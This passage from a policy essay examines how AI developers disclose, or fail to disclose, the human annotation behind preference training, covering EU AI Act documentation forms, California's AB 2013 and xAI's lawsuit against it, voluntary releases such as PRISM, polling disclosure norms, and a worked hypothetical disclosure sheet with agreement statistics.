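The remedy is for developers to publish their working documents where possible, with the dates, the models they helped train, and a statement of what they don't cover. A guide that shows crossed-out rules and admits that its section on humour is confusing is more informative than a polished summary. It is also riskier for the company, as Meta discovered, so developers will usually prefer the summary. Outsiders shouldn't treat a summary as proof of what happened unless someone independent has compared it with the originals.

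### Which costs apply to every disclosure

Privacy is a strong objection to releasing real conversations, or individual labels with demographic details, because nobody can undo the exposure. That objection doesn't apply to guidelines with invented examples, the aggregation rule or an overall agreement rate for a reasonably large group. Developers also have reason to keep quality checks secret while they are in use, because people could game them. Publication could make people less candid, depending on how closely it follows what particular people said. This effect is probably small for a short statement of a decision and its reasons.

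Only the risk of misreading applies to every disclosure, since readers can misunderstand even a single percentage. But they can also draw the wrong conclusions when a company publishes a behaviour policy and a table of benchmark scores but nothing about its annotators. They may assume that the model learned the company's rules without difficulty and that the annotators broadly agreed when judging its answers.

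## Partial disclosure: to whom, in what detail and when

A developer that won't publish its annotators' individual votes now can still show them to an auditor, publish only the totals, or release the votes after it has retired the model. Most objections to disclosure apply to a particular combination of audience, detail and timing. For example, publishing annotators' names would be harmful at any time, but guidelines that would help a rival today may be of little use to it in two years. Lawmakers and researchers have so far focused much more on audience and detail than on timing.

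### What researchers have asked for

Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of the problems with preference training lists details that companies should disclose and ties each to a risk. If a company describes how it selected and trained its evaluators, readers can judge whether those people might be malicious, unrepresentative or unable to do the job well. The company should explain how it chose the examples and, if they came from a public app, how it stopped people from deliberately submitting bad data. It should state what type of feedback it collected, because a choice between two answers carries less information than a written critique. It should also report its quality checks and how consistent its evaluators were.

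A separate entry on the reward model covers how the developer treated disagreement, for instance as random noise, which comes close to covering the aggregation rule. The list has no entry for the guidelines, the labels that reviewers changed or who settled disputes, though a conscientious company might cover these under training and quality checks.

Casper and colleagues had high-stakes and safety-critical uses in mind, and they left open whether the public or only auditors should see the details. They thought a company could usually describe its safety measures without revealing anything others could copy, and that when it couldn't, it could describe them privately to an auditor.

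Two older templates apply to datasets in general. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. It records who collected the data, how much they earned, how the labelling worked and whether the raw data still exist. CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) deals specifically with annotation. Its questions cover which parts of the task are subjective, how the researchers chose the wording of the instructions, whose perspectives they sought or screened out, what patterns they found in disagreements, and how individual answers became the final labels. Of the three templates, it is the closest to process disclosure as defined here.

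Developers of the best-known chatbots have adopted little of this for preference data. Google included a datasheet with its PaLM model in 2022, but the datasheet described the text used in initial training. OpenAI's paper from the same year answers most of the questions about human feedback that Casper and colleagues later listed, while the company's system card for GPT-5 answers almost none of them.

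### What European regulators can see

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can obtain fairly detailed documentation on request, while the public gets a summary. Developers can meet the documentation duties by signing a voluntary code, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which commits them to recording a fixed set of facts about each model by the time it goes on the market.

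The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form* for this purpose. One entry covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, "including methods and resources used to annotate data". The recommended length is 300 words, which must also explain any synthetic data and cover the data used for testing. A developer could name its vendors, say how many annotators it used and give an agreement rate in that space, but could also easily fill it without doing any of that.

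Tick boxes on the form show who may see each answer. The annotation entry is for national regulators and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. They can see it only if the AI Office requests it and states the legal basis and purpose, and they must protect trade secrets.

Companies that build products on the model automatically receive the entry on how the developer cleaned and processed its data, but not the entry on annotation. A firm building a counselling app is therefore told how the developer filtered advertisements out of web pages, but not who judged one reply to a suicidal user better than another. The firm can ask for more if it needs the information to understand the model's limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer.

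The form's entry on training gives a sample answer in which a developer trains its model on "a dataset of human preferences" in order "to align the model with human values". A developer could adapt that sentence without saying who the humans were, but Coyne argues that the claim depends on who they were and what they were there to do.

The AI Office can also request additional information that it needs for its work, which could include the guidelines or the agreement rate. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market. A regulator investigating a chatbot in 2034 could therefore read what its developer wrote in 2026, but the ten-year rule doesn't explicitly cover the guidelines and votes behind the documentation.

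Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both still have to comply with the Act itself. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, but mostly about matters such as usage policies. The models in the study were released before the code was final, so the finding is weak evidence about the code's effect.

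### What the European public can see

The public summary covers commissioned human feedback under "Other sources of data", where it is easy to miss. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" as an example for this section, alongside human data from reinforcement learning. The developer ticks "yes" and writes a description, but the template sets no minimum length and has no question about the number of annotators, their instructions or their disagreements.

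The rules for AI feedback are stricter than those for human feedback. A developer that trains on another model's judgements has to name that model if it is on the market, and otherwise provide information about it, but one that trains on people's judgements doesn't have to name the vendor or say which country the people live in. If either kind of judge has peculiar tastes, the chatbot may pick them up, so there seems to be little reason to tell the public more about the model than about the people.

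This is probably because the Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data went into training. Developers must give the most detail about scraped websites, listing the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content taken. The Commission also deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". But it says it also wants to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations, and for that a sentence on annotators would be more useful than a longer list of domain names.

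Developers have to publish the summary by the time a model reaches the EU market, or by August 2027 for models released before the rule took effect. The questions they must answer are undemanding, but the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* shows how general the answers can be. Its section on types of content lists "human-generated text, including general web content, reference materials, technical documentation" among the sources, which could cover either a paid expert's sample answer or a stranger's blog. OpenAI used the same description in its EU summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The three models may have had similar mixtures of data, but readers can't learn from this part of the summaries what changed between them.

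### What California requires about labels

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics the summary must cover, including the types of data points in each dataset, which for labelled data means "the types of labels used". A developer could presumably meet that requirement for preference data by saying that its labels mark one answer as better than another.

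The developer must also disclose whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified its datasets, and for what purpose. Dropping ties, reducing a 60–40 split to one record and reversing an annotator's choice all modify a dataset, so a determined regulator could argue that the law covers them. Even then, writing "we removed low-quality labels to improve accuracy" would probably satisfy the requirement.

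The filings are about as vague as the law allows, and readers learn little from them except that people were involved. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets "commissioned by Inflection AI". Anthropic's filing is more structured than OpenAI's, but *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a comparison of the two by the law firm Goodwin, says that both companies describe their data in broad categories and don't identify specific datasets.

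### xAI's challenge

xAI objected even to this and sued California in the last days of 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because they were secret. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

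California replied that these are facts about a product and help customers choose between models. "That is classic commercial speech," its attorney general argued, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts generally give states more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other kinds.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found it hard to conclude that xAI was likely to win because the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Most public arguments for secrecy about annotators also rely on generalizations and hypotheticals.

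xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that developers still had to file summaries in the meantime.

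The decision could affect more than summaries of training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other disclosure laws, including future ones. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in favour of transparency, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

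A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling suggests that the law could more easily require developers to disclose some parts of the feedback process than others. The court sided with X, Elon Musk's social network, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined terms such as hate speech, because it thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An agreement rate is a fact about how a company made its product, so a state could fairly easily defend a law requiring companies to disclose it. A law that made developers explain their rule on "illegal immigrants" would be much more like the California law.

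It is unclear whether the audits that Illinois introduced in a 2026 law cover data collection. Auditors who check whether a developer follows its own safety plan would examine annotation only if the plan mentioned it, and such plans mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A legislature that wanted auditors to examine annotation would do better to mention it explicitly in the law.

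### What some organisations publish anyway

The most detailed voluntary release is the PRISM Alignment Dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. (It is unrelated to the study of models' hidden instructions also called *PRISM*.) The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models and score the replies. They released about 8,000 conversations, with a code linking each person's scores to their survey answers. Anyone can therefore check whether the same people keep dissenting, or whether a model's ranking changes when only one country's scores are counted.

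This disclosure gives the most detail to the widest audience. It was possible because the participants agreed to it in advance and the researchers had no chatbot to sell. A commercial developer couldn't do the same with its existing data unless its annotators had given similar consent.

OpenAI came closer with a public-input exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested prompts and explain their choices, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly matched the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI proposed changes, adopted some of them, and explained why it deferred or rejected others. It also released the data.

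This is a rare case of a large developer publishing what people told it and what it decided in response. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI kept the authority to overrule them. But a company takes less risk when it designs an exercise for publication than when it publishes records of ordinary annotation work. The exercise also concerned OpenAI's behaviour policy, so it revealed little about the contractors whose judgements train the model.

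That October, OpenAI disclosed how often clinicians agreed when they judged ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped the company improve those answers, and some of them had compared over 1,800 answers from new and old models. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject, and that clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

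Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians approved an answer. If each clinician approved 80 per cent of the answers, two clinicians who were guessing would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent would be barely better than chance. If each approved half, guessing would produce only 50 per cent agreement. A developer that reports an agreement rate should therefore also report how often each label occurs.

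Still, OpenAI published how much the clinicians disagreed next to the flattering result, two months after a California couple sued the company over their son's suicide. Legal risk evidently doesn't always prevent such disclosures. It probably helped that OpenAI could present the figure as a caveat to good news, and that readers expect clinicians to disagree.

### What pollsters disclose

American pollsters settled most of these questions long ago. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members who publish a poll to disclose who paid for it, the exact wording of the questions, the population they meant to study, how they recruited the sample, how many people answered and when, and how they weighted the results. If anyone asks, they must supply some further technical details within 30 days. They don't publish respondents' names, and they must protect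 other information that could identify people.

The pollsters' rules show that pollsters can be held accountable while respondents stay anonymous. Readers can object to a loaded question or a lopsided sample without knowing how any particular person answered. Many pollsters accept these rules even though they compete for clients.

Enforcement relies mostly on embarrassment. In 2009, AAPOR publicly criticised Strategic Vision, a firm in Atlanta, for refusing to disclose basic facts about polls it had conducted before the previous year's presidential primaries. It had no power to fine the firm or close it. But clients and journalists can avoid pollsters who won't explain themselves, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight for years gave credit to firms that belonged to transparency schemes because it had found their polls more accurate. (Careful firms may simply be more willing to join.)

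The comparison between polling and annotation is imperfect. A polling question may be 20 words long, but annotation guidelines can run to hundreds of pages, and a company may have spent a lot of money developing them. An election eventually shows whether a pre-election poll was roughly right, while no later event tests annotators' judgements of tact. A representative sample matters only if the developer claims to be measuring public opinion. These differences justify changing the list of facts to be disclosed and delaying the release of some, but not abandoning the list.

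### A disclosure sheet for an invented project

A hypothetical company has trained a chatbot on 200,000 labels from 400 annotators. It paid five annotators to judge each of 10,000 pairs of answers, which produced 50,000 of the labels, and one annotator to judge each of the other 150,000 pairs. Annotators had to choose one answer from each pair, so there were no ties. The company publishes the sheet when it releases the chatbot, publishes the delayed items a year later, and lets an outside auditor see everything from the start.

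| Item | Entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' role | They applied the company's standards and did not represent the public | Public | Readers need this to interpret the other entries |
| People and pay | 400 annotators in three countries (160, 140 and 100), with median pay in each | Public | Each group is large enough to protect individuals |
| Vendors | The names of two companies | Delayed | A vendor's specialism could reveal current projects |
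| Sources of prompts | 70% written for the project, 30% from users who agreed to this use | Public | Percentages expose nobody's conversation |
| Users' prompts | Full text | Auditor-only | Software can miss identifying details |
| Guidelines, summary | Two pages, including which aims take priority | Public | Users can compare it with the behaviour policy |
| Guidelines, full text | All six versions, with dates and changes marked | Delayed | Rivals could copy rules that annotators still use |
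| Agreement rate | 68% on 10,000 pairs, of which 3,800 split 5–0, 2,600 split 4–1 and 3,600 split 3–2 | Public | It gives rivals no instructions to copy |
| Aggregation rule | Majority of five where available, otherwise one person's label | Public | It reveals no annotator's identity |
| Overturned labels | Reviewers checked 30,000 labels chosen at random and changed 2,700 (9%) | Public | It shows how often staff overruled annotators |
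| Disputed topic: terms for immigrants | The public policy office decided that the chatbot should follow the user's wording | Public | Users will encounter the rule anyway |
| Disputed topic: urging users to see a doctor | The medical safety office decided on once per conversation, except in emergencies | Public | Outside clinicians can challenge it |
| Arguments for and against both decisions | A summary without names | Delayed | Staff can argue freely while the dispute is fresh |
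| Record of who argued what | Emails and minutes | Auditor-only | Publication could discourage dissent |
| Quality checks | Current control tasks and signs of cheating | Auditor-only | Annotators could learn to evade them |
| Individual votes | Each annotator's choices, under a code | Auditor-only | Colleagues might recognise someone |

The five-way splits are included because 68 per cent agreement could mean that annotators divided 80–20 on every pair, or that they were unanimous on 36 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. With three judges per pair, both patterns would produce unanimous verdicts 52 per cent of the time, so publishing the splits wouldn't distinguish them. With five judges, the first pattern would produce 3–2 splits on about 26 per cent of pairs and the second on 40 per cent. The company's rate of 3–2 splits is 36 per cent, which is closer to the second pattern,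 so many of its majority labels would probably change if it hired five different people.

The entry on overturned labels should say that the checked labels were chosen at random. Readers could then estimate that reviewers would also have overturned about 9 per cent of the 170,000 labels that went into training unchecked, or about 15,300. If the entry gave only the 9 per cent figure, readers couldn't tell whether reviewers had checked only suspicious labels, in which case the rest might be much cleaner.

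A company could also quietly improve its guidelines during the year's delay. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of each version at release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a word. The *Model Documentation Form* already suggests using a hash to prove which model a document describes. A matching hash a year later would prove that the text had not changed, but the auditor would still have to check that annotators had worked from it.

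The auditor can test the public figures without publishing any private records. If the 9 per cent figure is right, reviewers should have changed about 27 labels in a random sample of 300 that they checked, with a margin of roughly 10 either way. If the auditor found 60, the company would need to explain the difference. The test works only if the auditor, rather than the company, draws the sample, and draws it from the complete records.
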